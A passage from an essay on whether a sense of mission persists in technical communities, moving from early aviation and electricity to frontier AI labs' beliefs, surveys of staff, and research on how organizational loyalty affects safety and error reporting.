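The family airplane was the most practical of these hopes. Henry Ford introduced a one-seat "Flying Flivver" in 1926 but lost interest after it crashed in 1928 and killed its pilot. In 1933 Eugene Vidal, head of the federal Bureau of Air Commerce, promised a "poor man's airplane" for $700, about the price of a Pontiac. Corn recalls in Afflictor's *Macy's Department Store In New York Sold Airplanes In 1946* that near the end of the Second World War, about 30 percent of *Ladies' Home Journal* readers who answered a survey expected to own an airplane.

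By 1950 aviation was central to both war and civilian life, but few households owned an airplane, and Corn finds that hardly anyone still saw flying as a holy cause. That belief faded when flying became ordinary, well before it became extremely safe, although people often associate the change with the safety of modern air travel. Around 1950, American airlines still had roughly one passenger death per 100 million passenger-miles, at least a hundred times the recent rate.

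Many of the people who believed that airplanes would bring peace were members of the public who had never built one, so the case is better evidence about admirers of aeronautical engineers than about the engineers themselves. The belief also faded slowly. It survived the First World War, even though airplanes bombed cities during the war.

Electricity had believers inside the profession, including Charles Steinmetz, a leading engineer at General Electric and a socialist. He thought power networks would push society toward cooperation because they work only if everyone coordinates. The American writer Henry Adams compared the moral force of the huge dynamos at the Paris exposition of 1900 to what early Christians had felt about the Cross. By 1930, about two-thirds of American homes had electricity, and people were mostly excited about other inventions. Excitement about electricity revived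 in the countryside during the New Deal, when roughly nine in ten farms still had no power. Nobody surveyed electrical engineers about their convictions, but probably few, if any, expect the grid to bring socialism today.

### What differed

Aviation and electricity differ from nuclear power and space flight in several ways that could explain why belief faded in the first two. One is frequent feedback. Airlines fly so often that design flaws show up within years, while the Shuttle flew only 135 times in three decades. But to weaken belief, the feedback has to bear on the technology's larger promise. Programmers find out within minutes whether their code works, but that isn't evidence about whether computers will set humanity free. The promise of an airplane in every garage was easier to test, because anyone could see whether people owned airplanes.

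A settled product probably also helps belief fade. By the late 1930s airlines were flying similar all-metal airliners, and engineers had turned to making them faster and cheaper. Nuclear engineers also settled on a standard product, the light-water reactor, but enthusiasts could keep believing in breeders and molten-salt reactors, which hardly anyone had built.

The case that outside regulation makes belief fade is weaker. Vidal was promising the public a cheap plane while his bureau licensed pilots and certified aircraft, so the regulator himself was promoting the belief. Nuclear power has had some of the strictest regulation of any industry and still has visionaries. Regulation can force a company to keep records and fix faults without changing what people there hope the technology will do.

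Slow growth does not explain much about why belief fades either. American airlines carried several times as many passengers in 1970 as in 1950, and the gospel did not return. In the invented lab, fast growth reduced the share of believers. Growth might still protect belief by giving people a reason to think the great change has only begun.

There are too few cases, with too many differences between them, for any comparison to isolate a single cause. The pattern that fits best is that belief lasts while its central promise is still open. People found that life with airplanes and electric light was better in many ways but recognizably the same, whereas nobody yet knows what life on Mars is like. Farmers without electricity in the 1930s also fit the pattern. AI research in the 1990s fits it badly, because many researchers had stopped mentioning human-level AI even though that promise was as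 open as ever. An open promise may be necessary for belief to last, but it is evidently not sufficient.

### Is the religion of technology itself in decline?

In *Secularization Comes for the Religion of Technology*, a 2024 essay in The Convivial Society, the technology critic L. M. Sacasas applies secularization theory to technology. He argues that the dominant faith Western societies have been losing is what the historian David Noble called the religion of technology. He offers this as a way to understand both a general sense of cultural stagnation and the noisy movements around AI, including effective altruists, who try to do the most good they can, and effective accelerationists, who want technology to advance as fast as possible. In the comments, he agreed that EPCOT, which Walt Disney planned as a model city of the future, was a good example because it had increasingly given up its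 original vision.

If Sacasas is right, a fervent manifesto may be a sign that its author can no longer take the audience's faith for granted. He made a similar point earlier on his blog, The Frailest Thing, comparing the 1939 New York World's Fair to a revival meeting for Americans whose faith in technology was fading. But by this reasoning, both proclaiming the faith and staying silent about it count as evidence of decline. If the faith has needed reviving since 1939, it may also have recovered each time.

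His thesis would be easier to test with repeated surveys of what the public and engineers expect technology to do for them. Even if the thesis is true of the public, it may not be true of a particular lab, because a society could lose its faith in technology while the remaining believers gather in the few places that build it. In the invented example, believers still got 40 percent of the jobs after their share of candidates fell from 30 to 10 percent.

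### When anything can count as a religion

One objection to calling technology a religion is that anything can qualify if only its function counts. Deagon (2021), in *The Tools that B(l)ind*, calls technology a theology partly because it is everywhere and binds people with rules that few of them understand, but the same is true of tax law. A Social Science Research Council essay defines the sacred as "a capacity or openness to what is beyond" humans, which would also cover astronomy. Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain, calls tech "the dominant religion of our time" in *Tech Agnostic*. But Western Sydney University's *Technology will never be a god* points out that religious language may be only salesmanship, because sellers have long made their goods seem divine.

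Noble's version is the hardest to test. In a passage quoted in Thought Shrapnel's *The madman is the man who has lost everything except his reason*, he wrote that modern technology and modern faith "are merged, and always have been". If so, even an engineer who cares only about the technical work is taking part in a religious project, and no observation could show that belief had faded.

Resemblances in content are more informative. The Immanent Frame's *Digital intervention* describes the Singularity, a predicted moment when AI surpasses human intelligence, as a fantasy about "a messianic robot God". Whether or not that is fair, it concerns an event that some people expect and their colleagues may not. The neutral definition of ideology has the same advantage, because under it tax law is not an ideology and an indifferent engineer does not have one.

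The neutral definition is still broad enough to cover most nurses and many schoolteachers. If programmers drop the hacker ethic and take up climate change as a cause, they still have a cause, but the hacker ethic has not lasted. Anyone who claims that belief lasts in a technical community therefore has to name the belief in advance and not substitute another one later.

### What would refute the persistence claim

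Kelly's complaint about studies of cults also applies to histories of technology. People write books about the dreams of rocket engineers, but hardly anyone studies what refrigeration engineers believed in 1920. A fair test would choose technical communities by size or age, before looking at their beliefs, and see what happened to each. If most had once shared a cause and lost it within a generation, the general claim that belief persists would be false, whatever happened in nuclear power and space flight.

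The narrower claim, that belief lasts while the central promise is still open, could also be false. To test it, researchers could ask people in one field the same questions every few years, as Leuba did with scientists, and record what they gave up for the cause. Suppose the promise was still open, but each new group of recruits believed less than the one before, and believers had stopped accepting lower pay or staying longer than their colleagues. That would be strong evidence against the claim, even if the mission statement had not changed.

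## Are AI labs becoming ordinary engineering organizations?

Several researchers have urged the AI field to become a proper engineering discipline, and others have predicted that AI will spread through society as slowly as electricity did. Neither group predicted that the people building AI would lose their larger convictions. Frontier labs have since acquired sales teams, shareholders and safety targets with deadlines, but the evidence suggests that their staff's expectations of AI still set them apart from ordinary companies.

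### Calls for an engineering discipline

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, accepted an award at a leading machine-learning conference and said the field had become alchemy. He granted that alchemists had contributed to metallurgy, dyeing and glassmaking, but they had also tried to turn base metals into gold. Rahimi complained that researchers adopted methods because they improved results, without knowing why. He thought this was fine for a photo-sharing service but not for health care, and he asked for simple experiments and theorems that would explain why the methods worked. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, objected that engineers have often built things before anyone had a theory of them. He added that researchers had once neglected neural networks for years because the theory was missing.

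Michael Jordan, a statistician and computer scientist at Berkeley, made a broader appeal in an April 2018 essay for a new branch of engineering that would combine computing and statistics with the social sciences. During his wife's pregnancy, an ultrasound scan had shown white spots near the heart of the fetus, and a geneticist told the couple that the risk of Down syndrome was now one in 20. Jordan found that the figure relied on an older study that had used a lower-resolution scanner. He suspected that the spots were noise that the newer machine could pick up. He compared systems like this to the bridges people built before civil engineering existed, some of which collapsed.

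Both men were urging a change, as the organizers at Garmisch had in 1968, so the persistence of belief in AI labs does not refute them. Jordan also had a view of how the world should change, so his proposed discipline had a mission too, though a different one from OpenAI's. *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021), which he co-wrote, rejects the dominant vision of machines that outperform people on their own. It argues that this vision concentrates power in an "engineering elite", and it favors systems that support human creativity and cooperation.

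### AI as normal technology

The best-known forecast of normality came in April 2025, when Narayanan and Kapoor called AI a normal technology. They meant this as a description, a prediction and a prescription. They described AI as a tool that people can and should control, and thought this would require neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They predicted that its transformative effects would take decades, because companies first have to turn new methods into products, then people have to learn to use them and organizations have to change, and each step can only happen so fast. They advised governments to reduce uncertainty and build resilience, including the ability to cope with unforeseen harms. They argued that if AI is normal, drastic measures designed to control a superintelligence would make things much worse.

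In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor explained that their timelines were slow because society adapts slowly, even if AI improves rapidly. Some readers had warmed to the thesis after the disappointing launch of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor told them that neither one weak product nor a breakthrough the next day would be a good reason to change their minds about it. This is consistent, but it makes the thesis hard to test against news from the labs. They did risk being wrong by predicting that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

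None of these predictions is about what people in the labs believe. A technology can spread at an ordinary pace while its builders expect it to transform civilization, as happened with electricity in Steinmetz's day. A lab full of people who care only about their salaries might also build something that changes the world within a year. So the talk of destiny at Anthropic is not evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor, and slow adoption of AI by businesses would not show that AI researchers have stopped expecting it to transform civilization.

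In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) sort views of AI by whether people take its transformative potential seriously and whether they take seriously the obstacles to its effects, such as regulation and organizational habits. They place many AI chief executives among those who see the potential but ignore the obstacles, a view they call technological determinism. They put some of the industry's strongest critics there too, because those critics rely mainly on slowing AI down to keep society safe. They place people who want to protect existing professions and institutions from change in the opposite group, which takes the obstacles seriously but not the potential. The three take both seriously. They think AI will continue to improve quickly, but that institutions will set the pace of its effects and need serious reform.

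In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought AI research was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. They hardly discussed it because they did not think it could remove the outside obstacles. In November 2026 the first item on the new group's research agenda was measuring progress toward self-improvement. In an early test, expert reviewers rejected research papers written by AI agents. The group plans to repeat the test as models improve. Narayanan and Kapoor kept their main thesis, but their change of emphasis resembles how Ana, the engineer in the earlier example, treated her forecast.

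### What people in the labs believe

The three best-known frontier labs all began with a mission. DeepMind's founders set out in 2010 to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. OpenAI's 2018 charter commits it to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Anthropic's charter, according to its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". These statements show how the founders wanted to be seen, and perhaps what they believed, but little about the thousands of employees who came later.

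*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including seven who worked at frontier companies, four who had left them and nine academics. All seven current employees said that colleagues regularly discussed AI that improves itself. One said that leaders raised the subject and encouraged staff to think about it. Another said that the discussions included people who were "not believers in AGI or something". Taking part in these discussions is therefore a norm at work and does not prove that someone believes in AGI.

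The academics described the opposite pressure. A professor said that in academia, people who don't criticize an idea look as if they don't know enough about it. A doctoral student said that anyone who brought up an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Berger's idea of a plausibility structure applies in both settings. Rapid self-improvement seems a normal topic inside a lab because the boss brings it up, but an embarrassing one in a university department because respected colleagues laugh at it. So agreement within either group is weaker evidence about AI than it seems.

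One lab researcher offered another explanation, which was that people inside the labs had watched progress over several two-year periods and seen the objections from each period turn out to be false. That would be a good reason for confidence if they remembered their own side's failed predictions equally well. Other participants said that "deep believers" tend to leave academia for the labs, and skeptics pointed out that companies have a motive to exaggerate because they have to impress investors.

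Only 25 of the 182 people invited to the study agreed to take part, and the researchers found ten of those 25 through personal contacts and recommendations. The study has even less evidence about other countries, which could help show whether the technology itself produces the belief. A Chinese professor told Field and colleagues that AI companies in China are "very application oriented" and mainly want to make money. If so, people can build much the same technology without the mission. But this was one person's impression, and there is at least one prominent exception. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese lab DeepSeek, has said that its goal is AGI.

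The profession as a whole is more divided than the labs. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, two-thirds of them academics. Their answers tended to form two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, thought others overstated the risk of catastrophe and wanted AGI sooner. The other expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own and wanted more caution. Asked whether people overstate catastrophic risks, industry engineers and researchers averaged 3.57 and safety researchers 1.57, where 5 meant strong agreement. About three-quarters of all respondents still agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about such risks.

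A single disagreement could produce most of this clustering without any ideology, since someone who thinks AI will never have goals of its own has a logical reason to think people can switch it off. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and fewer than 20 of those who replied were in industry, so the survey can't show what frontier labs believe. It does suggest that AI researchers in general are a poor guide to frontier labs, and that a prediction that technical communities will outgrow ideology could be right about the profession but wrong about the few companies with the most powerful models.

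In August 2026, Anthropic asked its own staff and a sample of American adults mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports the results, and a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the sample sizes as 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults. The last row of the table gives the results when the researchers put each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model.

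| Expectation | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of their current work by 2030 | 5% of workers | over half |
| AI cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |
| Growth of the US economy in 2030 implied by their answers (median) | 5.4% | 17.1% |

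The gap is large, but it seems to reflect different forecasts more than different ideologies. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. In both groups, people who expected AI to take over more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, to about the same degree. Sacher and colleagues conclude that the two groups reason about the economy in much the same way but disagree about how capable AI will become. Staff also report saving more time with AI, which may partly explain the disagreement.

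The respondents were only about a quarter of the staff Anthropic had by November, and enthusiasts may have been more willing to answer. Employees with shares also have a financial reason to be optimistic. More importantly, nobody asked them what ought to happen or what they would give up to bring it about, so the 91 percent is evidence of an unusual forecast, not of moral commitment.

The accounts of Anthropic's culture do describe such a commitment. The Washington Post report reproduced by Slashdot mentions twice-monthly talks to all staff, jokingly known as "Dario Vision Quests", and a belief at the company's core that Anthropic and Amodei "know what's best for the world". The survey measured expectations rather than convictions, which the Post's interviews covered, but the interviews reached few people. Together they make it likely that belief is common at Anthropic, though they don't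 show how common.

### Shareholders, sales targets and safety checklists

There is also plenty of evidence that AI labs are becoming ordinary organizations. In November 2026 Anthropic held a roadshow to persuade investors to buy its shares, and then listed on the Nasdaq. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company has grown from seven founders to more than 5,000 employees, and that it had a safety team before it had a product. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Anthropic replied that it remained true to its vision.

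Anthropic studies itself using measures a consultant might apply to an insurance firm. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that as AI agents spread through the company, it closed more sales per representative, processed more contracts and produced more code per person. By August, agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half the week to read everything their agents wrote. The automation is unusual, but sales quotas, contracts and an excess of reading are common in large offices.

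OpenAI has moved in the same direction. Narayanan and Kapoor saw GPT-5 as part of an industry shift from models to products, because its main improvement for ordinary users was choosing the right model for them. OpenAI also sends engineers to work with the tractor maker John Deere and with farmers on personalized advice about pesticides. A startup founder told Field and colleagues that many researchers worry mainly about superintelligence, while their employers have to raise billions of dollars and show investors growing revenue.

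Labs now also manage danger through formal procedures. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* page lists goals with target dates and records the outcomes. One goal, set in February 2026 with a deadline of January 2027, concerned jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking a model into giving help it should refuse. Anthropic had been paying outsiders to look for jailbreaks, and it wanted an internal method that could find those related to chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders combined. The company compared its automated system with the outsiders' results from April to September and declared the goal complete in October. It had earlier expressed only "moderate confidence" of success.

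This is close to what a sober engineering discipline does, with a defined task, a comparison and a deadline. But the company was grading its own work. A lab would also be unlikely to put this much effort in unless people there thought its models might help someone make a biological weapon. The procedure might therefore come from the belief, and if so, more procedures would not be a sign that belief is fading.

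Other documents are ambiguous in the same way. Anthropic's prospectus, the legal document describing its shares to investors, warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The founders may have put their deepest worry into a securities filing, or the lawyers may have added it to a list of possible risks. In the *Public Benefit Report*, Daniela Amodei, the company's president, wrote that she would not expect anyone to take its progress "on faith". She then described an Ebola team that used Anthropic's model Claude to produce its situation report in under an hour, sometimes saving most of a day. But the report's first measure of success, that "the technical problems of AI safety are solved", is not an ordinary business target.

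The founders have also limited shareholders' power over the company's mission. *Anthropic纳斯达克上市* (2026), an article from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reports that Anthropic issued a single special share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes and is controlled by its seven founders. Investors who dislike the company's priorities can sell their shares, but they cannot outvote the founders. The article adds that the founders can revoke their promise to give away 80 percent of their stake. Because they are free to back out, keeping the promise would be better evidence of their conviction than any essay.

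Weber's account of routinization helps explain how far AI labs have become ordinary organizations. Labs have the salaries, ranks and written rules he describes, and many newcomers presumably join for a career. But Anthropic's founders are still in charge, so its administration has become routine much faster than its leadership.

### The charge that belief in AI is a religion

Some critics think the labs' beliefs are more like a religion than a forecast. *Inside the cult of Anthropic* (d'Ancona, 2026), published in November 2026, calls the company's claims about averting an apocalypse "pious". One of Anthropic's investors described Amodei as more like a religious leader than a chief executive, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of an article in The Information. At a meeting with investors and advisers, a director suggested an advertising campaign about AI's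 benefits for medicine, of the kind large technology companies had run before. Amodei refused on the spot because he thought AI raised a more existential question. Anthropic later ran a television advertisement that began with gloomy images, including a row of tombstones.

The most developed scholarly version comes from the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres. In a 2024 paper they traced the pursuit of AGI to a bundle of movements they call TESCREAL (transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism). They say these movements share members, money and a hope that technology will produce superior beings and a utopia, and that they descend from early twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that this inheritance explains why so many researchers treat AGI as an unquestioned goal, and that talk of benefiting humanity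 helps companies avoid accountability. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites them among researchers who dispute the motives, values and scientific standing of claims about AGI.

In 2023 Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had led employees at a holiday party in chanting "Feel the AGI!" They also reported that he had burned a wooden effigy representing an AI with the wrong goals. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded another company to build superintelligence, so his belief evidently did not depend on his employer.

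Tracing ideas back to their origins, as Gebru and Torres do, can mislead. Siddiqi found that popular histories had greatly exaggerated cosmism's influence on Soviet rocket engineers, and many AI researchers may likewise have entered the field through a mathematics course or a well-paid internship. Even where the influence is real, an idea's origin doesn't determine whether it is true. Rituals such as the chant are also weak evidence, as they were in space flight.

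A better reply is to divide the belief into claims that can be checked against events. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, identifies three: AI will soon do most of the work of building better AI, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human, and those systems will transform the world very shortly afterward. Each claim predicts a direction, a speed and a scale. Williams thinks it would be wrong to dismiss the people who make these claims as charlatans, partly because AI pioneers and people with impressive forecasting records take the claims seriously, although informed people can share a mistake.

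Critics can also use the argument about motives against the skeptics. The LessWrong post *ai is not normal technology* suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay stays popular mainly because people, including the post's author, would like it to be true. That may well be right. People wish for ordinary life to continue, just as they wish for paradise, but neither wish discredits a forecast.

Gebru and Torres also make an argument that does not depend on religion or eugenics. Engineers can test a system with a defined purpose because they know what it has to do and under what conditions. But nobody can specify all the uses and conditions of a system meant to do everything, so Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can adequately test its safety. They recommend building systems for well-defined tasks. Their argument is close to Rahimi's complaint, and the problem it describes may be the most serious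 obstacle to AI becoming ordinary engineering, whatever a lab's staff believe. A lab can measure whether its filters stop known kinds of jailbreak, but the result is much weaker evidence of what a model will do in a situation nobody thought to test.

### What recent results support

Some expectations that outsiders might have called faith have come true. In the interviews of 2025, a frontier-lab researcher discussed the time horizon, which the evaluation organization METR defines as the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half of the time. Models were then completing software tasks of an hour or two. The researcher said that if the trend held, one could predict the date when they would reach 40 hours, and guessed that this would take another five doublings. METR (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to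 measure*, reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours by November on newer and harder tasks, which is roughly four of the five doublings in about 15 months.

The other example comes from Narayanan, a skeptic. In a 2026 comment, he recalled that a year earlier many people had hoped or feared that AI would soon write nearly all of a company's code. He accepts that this technical forecast has now basically come true at many companies and teams. But people also expected social changes to follow, with software output exploding and engineers becoming obsolete, and he says neither has happened so far. Teams deliver software somewhat faster, but the benefit to users is still unclear.

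The believers have also had false alarms. According to 凤凰网, before OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, Amodei's safety team worried that it might reach AGI. The worry delayed a billion-dollar investment from Microsoft by months. GPT-3 was nowhere near AGI. The delay may still have been sensible if the team thought the chance was small and the stakes were huge, but a fair record of the labs' foresight has to include this false alarm along with the successes.

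Results like these, however good, do not support some other beliefs. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) attributes two such beliefs to the technology's "prophets": that superintelligence is inevitable, and that only they can keep humanity safe from it.

AI time horizons have kept doubling while companies spend vast sums on chips and researchers, so the trend doesn't show what would happen if the companies stopped, or if governments stopped them. Nuclear reactors worked, but the world now has fewer than 500 of them instead of the 10,000 Weinberg planned for, mostly because of high costs, accidents and public opposition. Narayanan thinks a fully automated process in which AI builds its own successors is a practical target for regulation, which would make no sense if the process were inevitable. A lab can reasonably say that rivals would continue if it stopped alone, but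 that is a claim about competition, and several labs acting on it can bring about the outcome each of them calls unavoidable.

The belief that one lab is especially fit to lead has even less to do with capability. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all built very powerful models, so having built one doesn't show that any of them is fitter to lead than the others. Fitness to lead depends on judgment and restraint, which coding and mathematics benchmarks don't measure.

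People who accept the labs' forecasts can reach the opposite conclusion about who should lead. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, takes the danger of advanced AI as seriously as anyone at Anthropic. He told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed".

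## How a sense of mission can help or harm safety

Even if belief in the mission lasts at the frontier labs, it could plausibly help or harm safety. It could help because people with a mission work harder, take more care, make sacrifices for the goal, and have grounds to object when leaders betray it. It could also do harm, because loyalty leads people to excuse wrongdoing that helps the organization, and almost any risk looks acceptable when the goal seems important enough. People could then dismiss critics who don't share the mission and treat colleagues who have doubts as disloyal.

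Both causal chains can operate in the same organization, and even in the same person. Researchers have tested most of the links separately, in zoos, hospitals and offices, but hardly anyone has studied a whole chain from belief to accidents.

### Effort, sacrifice and moral outrage

Zookeepers earn little and have few chances of promotion, but many feel they were meant to work with animals. For *The call of the wild*, Bunderson and Thompson (2009) interviewed American zookeepers and then surveyed keepers at 157 zoos in the United States and Canada. Keepers with a sense of calling found more meaning in their work. They were also more likely to see it as a moral duty, to give up pay, free time and comfort for it, and to hold their zoo to a higher standard.

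This supports two links in the favorable chain, the willingness to make sacrifices and the readiness to object. Thompson told Brigham Young University, where he taught, that keepers with a calling feel "moral outrage" when they disagree with management, while others would only feel disappointed. But he and Bunderson also found them less flexible about change and more critical of coworkers. These keepers might therefore react to a tiresome safety rule with the same outrage as to a cut in the animals' food.

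The willingness to sacrifice can also work against safety, because people put up with dangerous conditions for a calling. Zookeepers with a stronger calling earned less, and Thompson suggested that managers may pay them less knowing they won't quit. Or zoos that pay badly may lose everyone who lacks a calling. Either way, managers have less reason to fix a problem that their staff will tolerate.

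The evidence that a calling raises effort covers many more occupations. *Calling and the Good Life* (Dobrow, Weisman and colleagues, 2023) combined 201 papers covering almost 186,000 people. Having a calling correlated with being engaged in one's work at .49, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. That is high for this kind of research, but most of the studies measured both at the same time, so an absorbing job may produce the sense of calling. Calling had almost no relationship with how long people had been in their jobs (.04), which is a reason to doubt the assumption in the earlier invented example that believers stay at a lab twice as long as their colleagues. None of the eight outcomes in the main analysis was about safety.

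Hard work can hide danger. The operations researcher Anita Tucker observed 26 nurses at nine hospitals known for good nursing. Each nurse ran into a problem about once an hour, usually missing supplies or information. In 93 percent of cases, the nurse found a quick fix, such as borrowing supplies from the next unit, and told nobody who could have prevented a repeat. The nurses were experienced and extremely dedicated, but they had little spare time and thought asking for help was a sign of weakness. Because they were dedicated enough to keep care going with quick fixes, the hospitals didn't learn what was wrong.

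### Wrongdoing for the organization's sake

The argument that a sense of mission harms safety starts with the claim that loyal employees will lie or break rules to help their employer. Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell (2010) tested this claim in two surveys of working people, reported in *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company*. They expected employees who identified strongly with their organization to be more willing to act this way. According to BYU's *Why employees do bad things for companies they love*, they were surprised to find that identification mattered only when employees also believed strongly in reciprocity, the idea that people should repay good treatment.

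In *When Employees Do Bad Things for Good Reasons*, Umphress and Bingham proposed that loyalty leads decent people to do wrong through "neutralization", in which they overlook the moral content of what they are doing. Purdue's *When helping crosses a line* lists typical cases from Umphress's work, such as softening numbers and "forgetting" to mention bad news, which employees often experience as being a good teammate. Such acts could keep a safety problem from reaching the people able to solve it.

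Later studies found a weak relationship between identifying with an organization and wrongdoing on its behalf. Dadaboyev, Paek and Choi (2023), in *Do gender, age and tenure matter when behaving unethically for organizations*, combined 31 samples with 8,861 people and estimated a correlation of .19. If both traits follow a bell curve, about 56 percent of the half of a workforce that identifies more strongly with the organization would also be in the half more inclined to such wrongdoing, compared with 44 percent of the other half.

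Steele, Rees and Berry (2024), in *The Role of Self-Interest in Unethical Pro-Organizational Behavior*, doubt that loyalty is the main motive for wrongdoing meant to help the company. On average, such wrongdoing had a correlation of .09 with traits and attitudes that point to concern for others, and .33 with ones that point to self-interest. But Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unethical pro-organizational behavior and actors’ work attitudes, behaviors, and performance*, found that people who do wrong for the company also tend to do more voluntary work for it and to have more negative attitudes toward their jobs, a combination that neither loyalty nor self-interest alone explains well.

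These results weaken the argument that a sense of mission harms safety, but they don't refute it. On the standard questionnaire, people report whether they would, for example, hide a product's faults from customers to help the company, so it measures what they admit they would do. It also measures attachment to an employer, which is different from belief in a cause. In *Re-examine the influence of organizational identification on unethical pro-supervisor behavior*, Sun, Shi and Wang (2022) argue that loyalty to an organization should make employees less willing to do wrong for a supervisor at the organization's expense. By the same reasoning, loyalty to a cause could make people less willing to do wrong for a company that claims to serve it. But at a lab whose staff own shares, one act can benefit the cause, the company and the employee's savings, and the employee may not know which of these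 was the motive.

### When a great end justifies a risk

Researchers have less direct evidence about whether pursuing an important goal makes people accept more danger, but a hypothetical example shows how it could. Suppose a lab's leaders think that staying ahead of a careless rival lowers the chance of a global catastrophe from 10 to 9 percent. They can stay ahead only by skipping a test, which adds a 0.1 percent chance that their own system causes the catastrophe. By their estimates, skipping the test is safer because it removes ten times as much risk as it adds.

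This reasoning is honest and might be right. But it fails if staying ahead is worth less than a tenth of what the leaders think, and they have no record of past catastrophes to help them estimate its real value. They also have a motive to overestimate it, since a high estimate implies that their company should win.

A mission to prevent a catastrophe can also make people more cautious. If an accident would defeat the mission's goal, people who believe in the mission have a reason to run safety tests. They are more likely to use the mission to excuse harms that leave the goal intact, such as an injured worker or a broken promise to a regulator. They are therefore probably most trustworthy about risks they see as threats to the mission, and less so about everything else.

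### Outsiders and doubters

There is good evidence that people discount criticism from outside their group. In experiments published in 2002, the psychologist Matthew Hornsey and colleagues showed Australians critical remarks about Australians. Readers took the remarks worse when they thought the critic was foreign rather than Australian. In a later experiment, foreign critics who had lived in Australia got no better a reception, so knowledge of the country did not explain the difference. Readers were more receptive if they thought the critic cared about the country. The experiments tested reactions to mild insults about nationality, not to safety warnings, but NASA's rejection of outside panels before the *Columbia* accident fits the pattern.

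One possible reason, described in *The Dark Side of Organizational Identification*, is that people who identify strongly with an organization take a threat to it as a threat to themselves. Ma (2019), in *The Effect of Leaders’ Pro-Organizational Unethical Behavior on Followers*, studied 300 students and 490 employees and found that those who identified with the organization also judged a leader's wrongdoing on its behalf less harshly.

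Colleagues punish people who object, even when the objection is moral. In three experiments, Wellman, Mayer and colleagues (2016) compared reactions to people who objected to something unethical and people who went along with it. The experiments used participants' own experiences at work, a biased hiring task online, and unethical behavior in a virtual team. Observers saw the objectors as less warm and treated them differently as a result. The penalty was smaller if the objector had legitimate power, because observers expect someone in that position to object.

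A mission could raise or lower this penalty. *Where there is light, there is dark*, a review of the harms of strong identification, repeats an earlier warning that people with little identity apart from their employer may suppress their disagreement. The psychologist Dominic Packer has argued instead that strongly committed members are often the ones who speak up, because they mind most when the group is damaging itself, while the less committed stay quiet or leave. In experiments with Alison Chasteen, he found that strongly committed students were more willing to voice disagreement with a group norm if they had thought about how it harmed the group rather than how it harmed individuals. So what believers do with a doubt seems to depend on whether they see the problem or the doubt itself as a threat to the group.

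### Why better teams can report more errors

Drug errors in hospitals are frequent enough to count, so they test openness better than rare accidents do. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) studied eight randomly selected units in two teaching hospitals, expecting well-led units to make fewer errors. For six months, investigators looked for errors by reading charts, visiting daily and collecting confidential reports. During that period, 159 of 289 staff returned a questionnaire about their unit. Detected errors ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per 1,000 patient days, and the rates were higher in units whose staff rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly, with a correlation of .74.

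The better managers' units either made more mistakes or were more willing to admit them. Edmondson favored the second explanation. The correlation with coaching was .79 for errors that came to light only because someone reported them, but .31 for errors that also appeared in the charts, which was too weak to rule out chance. A researcher who had not seen the error rates ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes, and the ranking matched the rates closely except for one unit. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager made her feel "on trial". But the study covered only eight units, and Edmondson acknowledged that she could not separate errors made from errors detected.

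The problem is that detected errors are a product of two unknowns,

$$D = E \times q$$

where *D* is the number of detected errors, *E* the number actually made and *q* the share that comes to light. Earlier research found that hospital reporting systems caught between 5 and 15 percent of medication errors. A unit that made half as many errors as its neighbor but revealed 15 percent of them, compared with the neighbor's 5 percent, would appear to be 50 percent worse.

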